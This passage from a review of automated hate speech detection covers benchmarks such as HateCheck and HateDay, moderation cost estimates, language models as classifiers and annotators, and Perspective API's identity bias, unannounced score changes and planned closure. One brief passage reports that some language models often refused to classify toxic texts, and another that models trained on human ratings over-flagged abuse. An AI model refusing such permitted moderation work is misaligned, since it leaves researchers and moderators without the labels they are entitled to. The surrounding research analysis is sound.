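French and Turkish have similar base rates of hateful tweets, so base rates can't explain why the French score is 15 times the Turkish one. Tonneau and colleagues say that detectors did particularly badly in non-European languages. That is clearly true of Turkish but less clear for Indonesian, where the score is a little below the English one and hateful tweets are also rarer. With 37 hateful tweets in one sample and 58 in the other, neither score is precise. The researchers also used these same tweets to choose the best detector for each language, which makes the scores slightly too high.

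HateDay also attributes poor results to a mismatch between the groups academic datasets concentrate on and those people most often attack in ordinary tweets. The 2024 survey shows how this can happen. Of the 478,326 labelled Arabic texts it covers, 403,688 come from a single collection of Jordanian tweets. Another Arabic dataset consists of replies to female journalists during protests in Lebanon. A detector trained on these may not recognize attacks on the groups people target in Morocco or Iraq. Even within one language, a word's meaning can depend on the country, as with an abbreviation for "Pakistani" that is neutral in Pakistan but a slur in Britain.

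The labels are also a problem. Agreement among the three annotators in the 2026 study was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50, and the lead author rechecked every tweet that any of them had called hateful. Tonneau and colleagues report the votes for 423 tweets whose final label was hateful. All three annotators had chosen that label for only 103 of them, and only one had for 169 (40%). The lead author's judgement therefore decided a large part of what counted as hate. Rechecking is sensible when so few tweets are hateful, because a few careless votes could otherwise fill the class with errors, but another reviewer might have produced noticeably different scores.

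### What HateCheck can and can't show

HateCheck was designed to check one behaviour of a detector at a time, not to imitate ordinary posts. This method, called functional testing, comes from software engineering. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues asked 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate what moderation systems get wrong. From these interviews and earlier research, they built 29 tests with 3,728 cases. Eighteen tests contain different kinds of hate, such as threats or disguised spellings, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that look similar.

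Most cases come from templates such as "I hate [group]", filled in with each of seven groups. Five annotators checked each case, and the researchers dropped any case if fewer than four agreed with its intended label.

They tried four detectors in December 2020 and January 2021: BERT fine-tuned on the Davidson data, BERT fine-tuned on the Founta data, Perspective API, and a commercial product called SiftNinja. These are the percentages of cases each classified correctly:

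| Test | Right answer | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 87 | 76 | 100 | 5 |
| Slurs used as insults | Hateful | 60 | 41 | 66 | 50 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Negated hate | Not hateful | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 76 | 66 | 90 | 9 |
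| All other cases | Not hateful | 36 | 49 | 48 | 87 |

Perspective wrongly flagged nearly all sentences that negate hate, such as "No Ruritanian deserves to die", and it also caught every direct threat. This suggests that it reacted to a group's name near violent words and mostly ignored the "no". SiftNinja got 96% of the negated sentences right, but only because it flagged almost nothing. Results on harmless sentences therefore have to be read alongside results on hateful ones.

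The cases also showed a bias that an overall score would not reveal. On identical templates, BERT trained on the Davidson data was right 35% of the time when the group was women and 69% to 74% of the time for each of the other six groups.

Failing a HateCheck test is strong evidence of a weakness, since the sentences are short and the right answers are clear. Passing is weaker evidence because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, it shows only that a detector lacks one particular fault. Real posts are often unclear because they are humorous or depend on the rest of a conversation, and HateCheck leaves out both kinds. It excludes humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

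HateCheck's total score means even less, because it depends on how many cases the researchers wrote for each test, not on how often such sentences occur online. Flagging every case would be 69% accurate, better than either version of BERT (63% and 60%). Averaging HateCheck into a single figure, as the HateDay comparison does, discards most of what makes it useful.

Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages in *Multilingual HateCheck*, which has 36,582 cases. They fine-tuned a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese data, and it had a macro F1 of 73 to 85 on held-out texts from those datasets. But it correctly classified only 22% of the Portuguese sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, and only 10% of those in Arabic, which was not in its fine-tuning data.

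### Sending the highest scores to people

A detector that is poor at flagging hateful posts can still help human moderators decide what to read first if it ranks posts well. Among the top 3.2% of tweets by score, roughly one in 22 is hateful, compared with one in 345 in a random sample, though moderators would still have to read many tweets that aren't hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system. Their moderators start with tweets with both a high hate score and a lot of early engagement (likes, replies and shares). Each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour, and three people read every tweet. With the staffing that X (formerly Twitter) reported in 2023, this would prevent 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Nearly all the benefit would be in English, French and German.

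| Goal, in all eight languages | Moderator positions | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| The same, with one reader per tweet | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 | 16.6% |

Preventing engagement with hateful tweets is cheaper than finding every one because most get little attention. Two thirds had no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of the engagement. For English alone, preventing 80% of engagement would cost about 1.3% of revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act.

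The researchers conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money, rather than because of technical limits. The simulation only partly supports this. It ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes, then measures how much of that same engagement moderation would have prevented. In practice, moderators could rank tweets this way only after the ten minutes had passed, so they could prevent only later engagement, which early engagement predicts imperfectly. The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read, although the study's annotators often disagreed.

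The cost estimate could be too high or too low. The main text calls it an upper bound because platforms probably use fewer readers per tweet, while the supplement calls it a lower bound because it leaves out management, training and equipment. Even if the true cost for English were several times the estimate, it would still be below the maximum fine.

### Live moderation and other platforms

Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets in the same study were gone, including those their authors had deleted. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted them, almost the same as the 8.2% of other users. Scams and adult content disappeared far more often.

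This evidence is more about enforcement than detectors. Twitter's software may have found many of these tweets and ranked them too low for anyone to read, or moderators may have seen them and left them up. Elon Musk also bought the company about a month after the tweets were posted, though the researchers think the earlier team did most of the enforcement they measured.

Platforms' own figures rarely show how well detection works, because they count what a platform acted on and leave out what it missed. Twitter's last transparency report before the company's sale listed hate speech among the categories it acted on most, which can be true even if most hate speech stayed online. In X's 2024 figures, which Tonneau and colleagues used to estimate staffing, hate speech accounts for 31% of manual moderation decisions, but this doesn't measure recall either. Regulators haven't provided the missing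 figures. The European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, but for breaking transparency rules. A separate inquiry into how X handles illegal content was still open when Tonneau and colleagues wrote.

Studies of other platforms use smaller samples, most of them not random. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) tests the language model GPT-4o on 133 Bluesky posts, three of them hateful. The model flagged one of the hateful posts, missed the other two, and flagged one that wasn't hateful. Its accuracy was 97.7%, the same as if it had flagged nothing. Three hateful posts are also too few to estimate recall.

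A strict threshold can make flags much more reliable. For *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), an experiment in Nigeria, researchers looked for users who spread ethnic hate by selecting people who had posted, shared or liked at least two posts that scored above 0.9 for hate and above 0.5 for targeting an ethnic group. When they reviewed 50 of these users by hand, about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate, though with such a small sample the true figure could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. The review couldn't measure how many hateful users the rule missed, which matters less when choosing participants for an experiment than when protecting people from abuse.

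Base rates also differ between sites. *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2025) used a classifier that labelled 11.2% of about 477,000 posts from the forum 4chan as hate. Nobody checked all those posts by hand, so the true share may be different. If the classifier had the error rates of the imaginary detector at the start of this section, about 8.3% of the posts would be hateful and 59% of its flags would be correct. On a set of tweets of which 0.7% were hateful, the same detector would flag 5.5%, nearly eight times the true share. Anyone who uses a detector to measure how much hate a site contains therefore needs to check a random sample by hand and correct the total.

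## Do large language models detect abuse better?

Large language models usually transfer to new datasets better than BERT. When the training and test texts come from the same dataset, large language models are only slightly better than BERT and sometimes worse. A model given only a prompt often scores lower than one fine-tuned on the dataset, partly because a short prompt doesn't explain how the dataset's makers used their labels. Most published comparisons cover small or older models, so the best models of December 2026 may score higher.

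### Five ways to use a language model

A large language model generates text one piece at a time, so it can classify a comment by generating an answer to a question about it. Researchers use these models in five main ways:

1. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only an instruction and the comment, for example "Is this text hateful? Answer yes or no."
2. In few-shot use, the prompt also contains a handful of labelled comments.
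3. In fine-tuning, researchers train the model further on thousands of labelled comments. To save memory, they often train a small set of added weights and leave the rest alone.
4. With a checklist, the model answers several narrow questions about a comment, and a simpler program turns the answers into a verdict.
5. As an annotator, the model labels a large collection of texts, and a smaller, cheaper model learns from those labels.

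Adding examples to the prompt doesn't reliably help. Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta (2025), in *From BERT to Qwen*, found that eight examples raised the F1 of Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, by 0.15 to 0.20. But *From Specialization to Generalization*, an August 2026 study of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, found that every few-shot prompt it tested scored below the zero-shot prompt. Gemma had done badly without examples, so the examples may mainly have shown it what the labels meant.

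### The definition in the prompt

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, split definitions of hate speech into their elements and recombined them into increasingly detailed prompts. Changing the definition changed the models' performance on three datasets, but in no simple pattern. Adding an element about a particular type of hate helped with HateCheck cases that required fine distinctions.

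Adding a definition to the prompt may narrow what a model labels as hate more easily than it widens it. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four models on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They then added HateCheck's definition to the prompt. One model missed more hate against immigrants, a group the definition doesn't mention. Models also still missed hate against women, even though the definition includes sex.

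Prompts sometimes leave out a labelling rule that nobody could guess. In one HatEval task, a tweet counts as targeted only if it is aimed at an individual, whereas in other datasets tweets aimed at groups also count. On the pair of HatEval tasks that includes this one, GPT-5 mini scored 35.0 and a much smaller model trained on HatEval's labels scored 80.0. The gap is weak evidence about which model recognises abuse better, because the smaller model could learn the rule from those labels.

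### Comparisons within a dataset

Mon Gomis and colleagues compared models small enough to run cheaply. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5-0.5B slightly outperformed DistilBERT and a version of RoBERTa trained on tweets, both of which had F1 scores above 0.80 on each class. They used a single dataset, which they had rebalanced so that half of it was hateful.

Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, tested larger models. These are the macro F1 scores before they applied any augmentation:

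| Model | Gab and Reddit | Stormfront forum | Tweets with implicit hate | All merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.912 | 0.815 | 0.483 | 0.863 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 0.903 | 0.802 | 0.487 | 0.857 |
| RoBERTa | 0.902 | 0.811 | 0.480 | 0.856 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.842 | 0.733 | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Word weights (Delta TF-IDF) | 0.874 | 0.558 | 0.412 | 0.777 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about 160 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, but it beat RoBERTa by less than a point on the merged data. It also ranked the texts worse, with an AUC of 0.858 against RoBERTa's 0.918. The results on implicit hate are hard to interpret because AUCs ranged from 0.31 to 0.59, and a score far below 0.5 suggests a fault in the data or the setup, not just difficult tweets.

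*From Specialization to Generalization* found a much bigger gap between fine-tuning and prompting. After fine-tuning on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets, rewritten as questions and answers, Qwen3-4B averaged 70.3 across 17 test tasks. The best published systems averaged 68.5, and GPT-5 mini, working from a prompt, averaged 55.3.

However, many of the 17 tasks require something other than deciding whether a text is abusive, such as sorting sexist posts into fine categories or rewriting a toxic sentence politely. The table gives macro F1 on the five that require only that yes-or-no decision, including results for a version of the model trained on every dataset except the one it was tested on.

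| Test | Qwen3-4B, prompted | GPT-5 mini, prompted | Qwen3-4B, tuned on other datasets | Qwen3-4B, tuned on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI 2018 (misogyny) | 59.8 | 70.9 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| EDOS (sexism) | 66.7 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| HASOC 2019 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| HatEval 2019 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| OffensEval 2020 | 80.8 | 89.7 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Average | 67.4 | 74.6 | 73.2 | 78.2 |

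On these questions, the tuned model's lead over GPT-5 mini shrinks from 15 points to less than four. Without training data from the test's own dataset, the tuned model falls slightly behind. That is still a good result for a model that a site could run on its own hardware. A larger version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged only 1.4 points more across the 17 tasks.

HatEval is again the exception. BERT also did badly after training on it, so its training tweets seem to represent its test tweets poorly. A prompted model has an advantage here because it isn't trained on those training tweets.

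### xList-Hate: ten questions and a decision tree

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, never ask the model whether a text is hate speech. They ask ten narrower questions:

1. Does the text target anyone because of a protected characteristic, such as race or religion?
2. Is it derogatory because of that characteristic?
3. Does it use slurs or negative stereotypes?
4. Does it dehumanise a group or demonise it as a threat?
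5. Does it blame a group for society's problems?
6. Does it call for excluding a group or denying it equal rights?
7. Does it threaten a group or wish it harm?
8. Does it call on others to attack a group?
9. Does the writer seem to endorse the message, rather than quote it, report it or joke?
10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked?

The model answers each question from a separate prompt, which contains a short explanation and some examples but none of its other answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns. A decision tree then learns from a dataset's labels which patterns the dataset's annotators considered hateful.

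The tree checks one answer at a time, and each answer determines which one it checks next. Suppose the text is "Ruritanians are vermin", and the model answers yes to questions 3, 9 and 4 and no to questions 7 and 5. In one published tree, these answers lead to a group of training texts, 60% of which were hateful, so the verdict is "hateful". A moderator can see which answers produced the verdict, but not why the model gave them.

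With Mistral 24B, the checklist scored 8 to 18 AUC points higher than a prompt that asked directly whether a text was hateful. The checklist also used examples and a trained tree, which the direct prompt lacked, so some of the gain may come from those rather than from splitting up the question.

Fine-tuning is a tougher rival. Girón and colleagues trained on three datasets in turn and tested each detector on the same dataset and on four others. These are the AUC scores for Mistral 24B, with BERT for comparison:

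| Training data | Test data | Mistral, checklist | Mistral, fine-tuned | BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Same | 0.842 | 0.912 | 0.869 |
| | Four others | 0.897 | 0.910 | 0.742 |
| HateXplain | Same | 0.830 | 0.924 | 0.866 |
| | Four others | 0.901 | 0.658 | 0.688 |
| Stormfront | Same | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.845 |
| | Four others | 0.863 | 0.809 | 0.665 |

With Mistral 24B, the checklist scored best on unfamiliar data, but across all eight language models and three training sets, fine-tuning had the higher cross-dataset AUC in 16 of 24 comparisons. The 0.658 probably also reflects a failed training run, because it includes a nearly random 0.524 on HateCheck, where the other seven models scored 0.77 to 0.95 after the same training.

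Girón and colleagues base their claim of greater robustness mostly on relative AUC, which divides a detector's AUC on another dataset by its AUC on the dataset it was trained on. A low score on the training dataset therefore raises the ratio. DeBERTa trained on HateXplain had an AUC of 0.149 on HateXplain and 0.288 on the other datasets, both far worse than guessing, yet its average relative AUC of 194% was the highest in the study.

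After training on Measuring Hate Speech, Mistral 24B beat BERT by four points on that dataset and by 17 on the others. Testing only within one dataset would have missed most of this advantage. In 23 of the 24 cases, the fine-tuned large language model transferred better than all four BERT-type encoders.

### Old blind spots

Current models do much better on HateCheck than the detectors of 2021 did. Wang and Song's four models scored between 0.953 and 0.966 in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. The best of the four detectors in the original HateCheck study would have scored 0.69 by the same measure.

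Some large language models still miss hate against women more often than hate against other groups, though the gap is smaller than in the original study. Across 325 hateful templates in which only the group's name changed, Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than its average for the other six groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. MiniMax showed no clear gap. In the original study, BERT trained on the Davidson data classified statements about women correctly roughly half as often as statements about the other groups.

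The models also had to explain their verdicts. When a template said that the writer couldn't stand members of a group "like you", Hy4 described the version about women as aimed at an individual and the version about trans people as an attack on a group. Its explanations showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women but caught others. Wang and Song acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but the pattern gives developers something specific to test.

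Models also flagged harmless texts about some groups more often than harmless texts about others. Nearly all of this difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared the same sentences across groups, because the false alarms came largely from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Mentioning a group therefore seems to cause fewer false alarms than it did with older detectors, but reclaimed slurs still cause them.

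How developers train a model can affect whether it flags too much or too little. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, trained to follow written instructions, flagged too little abuse. LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, also trained on human ratings of their answers, flagged too much. The study's explanation was that training on ratings makes models more cautious. These models are old, but GPT-5.6 Terra also flagged too much in the 2026 test on Arabic comments.

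### Hostility that sounds reasonable

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested arguments that contain no insult but lead the reader to a hostile conclusion. Such an argument might read, "Every town deserves to be safe. Crime went up when the Ruritanians came." Neither sentence calls for expelling Ruritanians, but together they suggest it.

To build the benchmark, the researchers used DeepSeek-V3.1 to extract hostile conclusions from real hateful posts. A language model then generated a supporting premise for each conclusion and split it into a widely shared value and a claim about the targeted group. Only the value and the claim appear in the final text. At each step, a search favoured arguments that strongly supported the conclusion and were easy to follow. This produced 4,745 texts about 28 groups.

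Encoders, general language models and models built for moderation all did worse on these texts than on openly hateful ones. Showing the models the hidden steps of the argument improved detection, which suggests that part of the difficulty is working out the conclusion.

The test itself causes part of the drop, because the researchers kept only texts that passed a safety filter, and any detector that resembles the filter will tend to miss them too. It is also unclear whether a site should remove such texts. They were designed to break no explicit rule, and a detector strict enough to catch them might also flag honest arguments about crime or immigration.

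### Language models as annotators

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, compared GPT-5 mini with human annotators on 7,838 machine-written texts about identity groups. The model gave the same label as the humans 86.4% of the time. It marked 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. F1 varied by group, from 0.75 for texts about Asian people to 0.96 for texts about Christians. Anyone who used these labels to compare how much hate each group receives could mistake the model's errors for real differences.

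Such labels can still be useful for comparing detectors. Becker and colleagues summarise *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) as finding that language models can't directly replace human annotators, but their labels can preserve the detectors' ranking. This can happen because wrong labels often lower every detector's score by a similar amount. The ranking is less likely to be preserved if one detector shares the annotating model's biases, for instance because both come from the same model family.

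In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used four language models to label about 240,000 web texts for training smaller models. Their best method learned from human-labelled data how far to rely on each model's labels. Adding its labels to human ones raised the F1 of Llama3.2-1B from 54.8 to 65.4 across 16 test sets. Qwen2.5-14B gained only 0.6 points, probably because the labels added little to what it had already learned.

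The benefit for BERT is less convincing. Adding about 46,000 texts labelled by Qwen2.5-14B raised its overall score from 71.6 to 75.2. BERT improved by 29 points on the 2017 Davidson tweets, but it got worse on nine of the other 15 test sets, and its scores across all 15 fell by an average of about one point.

Fasching and Lelkes found in *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) that different language models often disagree markedly about the same content, according to Girón and colleagues. Instructions can add to the disagreement. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave four models 16 personalities and found that the assigned personality affected their verdicts. On the Davidson data, disagreement with the human labels frequently exceeded 70% for almost all the models. This may be largely because of how the models treated tweets that are offensive but not hateful, which make up most of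 that dataset.

*Digital Guardians* (2025), which ran GPT-4 and two moderation services on German news comments, warns that most of the systems it tested can give different results on repeated runs. Its BERT classifier always gave the same result on the same hardware, which may matter to a site that has to explain its decisions to users.

### Cost and speed

Labels from language models are cheaper than human annotation. Becker and colleagues budgeted $15 for GPT-5 mini, which labelled more than 16,000 new texts for less than a tenth of a cent each. Yahoo's crowdworkers received two cents a comment in 2016.

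Speed matters when moderating a large site. On one graphics processor, the xList-Hate checklist took 0.6 seconds per text with Mistral 7B and 2.7 seconds with Gemma 27B. A million posts would therefore take about a week with Mistral and a month with Gemma. Asking a single question is much faster than running the checklist. Dang and colleagues' version of Mistral 7B labelled about 17 texts a second, though on a different processor.

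Kath and colleagues therefore expect large sites to use small, fast models for most posts and save language models for difficult cases, such as sarcasm. But the language model can then catch abuse only in the posts that the first model passes on. In the 2026 Twitter study, the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores contained about half of the hateful ones, so a perfect language model that processed only those tweets would still miss the other half.

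Refusals are another practical problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) cites studies in which some accurate models often refused to classify toxic texts. Girón and colleagues avoided refusals by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", which a site can do only if it has access to them.

### Old mistakes and public test sets

Some of the errors that inflated earlier scores have probably returned. Nge and colleagues report that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training texts, raised their word-weight model's macro F1 on Stormfront from 0.558 to 0.982, with an accuracy of 0.982 as well. But only 11% of the Stormfront sentences are hateful, so an accuracy of 0.982 would normally go with a macro F1 of about 0.95. Accuracy and macro F1 also match on the other three datasets, which suggests that the test texts were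 evenly balanced and so included augmented ones.

The paper's description fits this explanation. Nge and colleagues augmented only the training data, but they scored this model by cross-validation within that data. Altered copies of a sentence could then be in both the training and test folds, much like Agrawal and Awekar's copied tweets. Mon Gomis and colleagues also describe oversampling their data before splitting it, though they don't say how many texts they copied.

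Another problem with language models is that their pretraining data may include public test sets. *From Specialization to Generalization* distinguishes between a model that has seen a test text and one that has also seen its label. Models have very likely seen the texts when these are tweets and forum posts. Having seen the labels is more serious and harder to check, since most companies don't publish their training data. There is only one test set that the researchers are confident models haven't seen, because its organisers never put it online. The researchers removed duplicates from their own training data but don't describe checking whether texts from one dataset also appear in another's test set.

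HateCheck's cases and labels have been public for years, so the high scores of 2026 may partly reflect contamination. Memorisation can't fully explain them, though, because the published file gives the correct label for every group's version of a template, and a model that had simply memorised the file wouldn't miss the versions about women.

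## How far did research depend on Perspective API, and what does its closure change?

Researchers relied on Perspective most for measuring toxicity, both in social media posts and in text written by language models. After the service ends on 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to rerun those measurements. Sites that use it only to moderate comments will lose much less, because they can switch to other tools.

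### How Perspective works

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw that programs use to score text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for narrower categories such as threats and insults. TechCentral.ie's *Google’s new AI adopts new ‘Perspective’ on abusive comments* (2017) described the main score as an estimate of how likely users are to perceive a comment as toxic. A comment can therefore score 0.9 without being extremely offensive, if readers are very likely to consider it toxic.

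Jigsaw's *Research* page describes Perspective as joint work with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, and its list of the project's public datasets includes the Wikipedia comments that Wulczyn and colleagues labelled for personal attacks. Google's February 2017 launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, says the first model was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled comments. The New York Times, an early tester, had moderators reviewing about 11,000 comments a day and could allow comments on only about a tenth of its articles. Nieman Lab (2017) lists The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia as the other testers. VentureBeat reported that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day by 2021.

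The early models handled one language each. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, described a multilingual model that takes text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. At each position, it uses a weighted blend of blocks of one to four bytes, so it has no fixed vocabulary and "id1ot" can't be an unknown word. The researchers pretrained it partly on 4.6 billion comments and messages, then trained it on 38 million labelled records, most of them English.

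Jigsaw used this model to add ten languages in December 2021 and kept the older models for the languages it already supported. On comments from Perspective's traffic, the new model had an average AUC of 0.919 across 12 languages, against 0.840 for a multilingual BERT pretrained on comments. In English, BERT was slightly ahead (0.982 against 0.977). Outsiders can't check these figures because the test comments are private.

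### Identity words

Early versions gave high scores to harmless sentences that mentioned certain groups. In slides for Data Council, Jigsaw gave the example "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which scored 0.82.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a study by Jigsaw staff, traced the problem to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic Wikipedia comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so nearly 60% of those containing "gay" must have been toxic. A model trained on these comments could lower its error by treating the word itself as an insult.

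To measure the bias, they put 50 identity words into templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]". This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. An unbiased model would make errors at the same rate whichever identity word the sentence contained.

They corrected the data by adding 4,620 harmless texts from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that the affected words were no longer unusually common in toxic text. They balanced the data separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles.

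The correction reduced the differences in false alarm rates between words by 29%, while the random texts slightly increased them. AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959. The published total of the differences, 74.1, is higher than 50 words could produce in one model, so it is probably the sum over all ten training runs. If so, a word's false alarm rate differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 points before the correction and 11 points after it.

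*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) then compared the versions of Perspective from before and after the correction. One of its measures is the probability that a harmless sentence about a group scores lower than a toxic sentence about anyone else, which should be close to 1.

| Word in the template | First version | Sixth version |
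|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more than half the time.

Template sentences are an easy test, so Borkan and colleagues also used 1.8 million real comments, including 450,000 that people had labelled for the identities mentioned. The correction seems to have worked only where Jigsaw applied it. On comments under 100 characters, the newer version was better for most groups, but not for some, including Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no extra harmless text. Across comments of all lengths, little changed.

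Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains this more simply, saying that most training comments containing terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. According to Dixon and colleagues' figures, most comments containing "gay" were toxic, but only about one in nine of those containing "black" or "white" were. Google may have been describing a different set of comments.

When the bias became news, Jigsaw told Fortune (2017) that Perspective was an early-stage technology that would "naturally improve over time". It improved, but unevenly. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* still found higher scores for text about people of colour and gay people after the correction. Lees and colleagues found that, in the multilingual model, the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual" scored 0.5 or less on the measure in the table, about as bad as "homosexual" in the first English version.

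### What researchers used it for

In April 2026, a group of researchers responded to the planned closure with a survey of papers that use or study Perspective, which they later revised. They searched three databases, read the relevant passages of 397 papers and followed citations from datasets. This gave them 241 papers:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with another detector | 83 |
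| Grading text from language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training text | 29 |
| Studying Perspective itself | 18 |

The first row shows a weak form of dependence, since a team that compared its detector with Perspective could have chosen another system. The next three rows, 140 papers in all, show stronger dependence because Perspective supplied the measurement or determined what a model could learn from. The survey doesn't show what share of all toxicity research these papers make up. Jahan and Oussalah had collected 463 papers on hate speech detection by early 2021, so most of the field probably didn't use Perspective.

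Perspective was understandably popular. It was free and needed no training data. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the 2026 study by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, its score for attacks on identity beat the other detectors in all eight languages. Perspective's popularity also became a reason to use it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) graded seven language models with it, partly because of its "established credibility in academic research". *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to score every text in a replication study. Both studies acknowledge that it has biases.

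### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and didn't always announce it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Researchers give a language model the first part of each sentence, let it write a continuation, and have Perspective score the result.

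Perspective API scored 21,744 of the collection's prompts above 0.5 for toxicity when the collection came out in 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46% (the paper says 49%). Anyone who compared a new model's scores with published ones from 2020 could have mistaken the change in Perspective for progress in language models.

Rescoring old outputs with Perspective also changed how language models ranked. The public benchmark HELM had scored 37 models with Perspective as it added them. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, 24 models changed places, though only 13 had new scores. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. If 1.7 percentage points can move a model 12 places, many of the models must have been nearly tied, and the ranking would have been fragile even if Perspective had not changed.

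Pozzobon and colleagues didn't check the scores against human judgements, so the newer version may well have been more accurate. That would help moderators, but any unrecorded change is a problem for researchers comparing results across years. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the texts they scored and the date of scoring, and rescore old texts before making comparisons. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a control set and rescore it whenever they add a model.

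Version numbers would have made this much easier. In 2019, Borkan and colleagues could choose between two numbered versions of Perspective API. By 2026, the survey team could find no public version number, so it had to record the time of each request.

### One definition at every stage

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity suits a newspaper that wants readers to stay in a discussion. It is less suitable for measuring hate speech, since a polite argument for expelling a minority may score low and friendly swearing may score high. The survey found papers that claimed more than the score could support.

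Comparisons between countries are especially risky. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so a study could conclude that Germans are ruder when only the scoring differs. The survey team also cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

They argue that Perspective's mistakes became harder to notice when researchers used it at several stages of building a language model. Suppose it gives high scores to harmless sentences about gay people:

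1. A developer uses Perspective to filter the training text, which removes many of these sentences.
2. The model learns less about gay people and mentions them less often, or mostly in hostile contexts that the filter missed.
3. Perspective grades the model's output. If the model now avoids the subject, its toxicity score falls, and the filter appears to have worked.

A person reading the output might notice what was missing, but Perspective's scores wouldn't show it, because Perspective would have flagged the missing sentences. The same problem can arise when researchers use Perspective both to label the data for a new detector and to evaluate the detector. RealToxicityPrompts has a milder version of this problem, because it used Perspective's scores both to select sentences for the collection and to measure how toxic the continuations were.

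The argument is sound, but nobody has measured how large the effect is. The survey team say their case rests on qualitative evidence. A direct test would be to train two models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and have people judge what each writes about the affected groups.

The team also slightly overstate the lack of documentation when they say that Perspective documented none of its annotation guidelines, because Borkan and colleagues' raters followed guidelines that Perspective had published. Outsiders can't tell, though, whether Jigsaw used the same ones for later models. The team point out that Jigsaw published more about its tool than competitors did about theirs, so the long list of known faults doesn't show that Perspective was worse.

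### The closure and the archive

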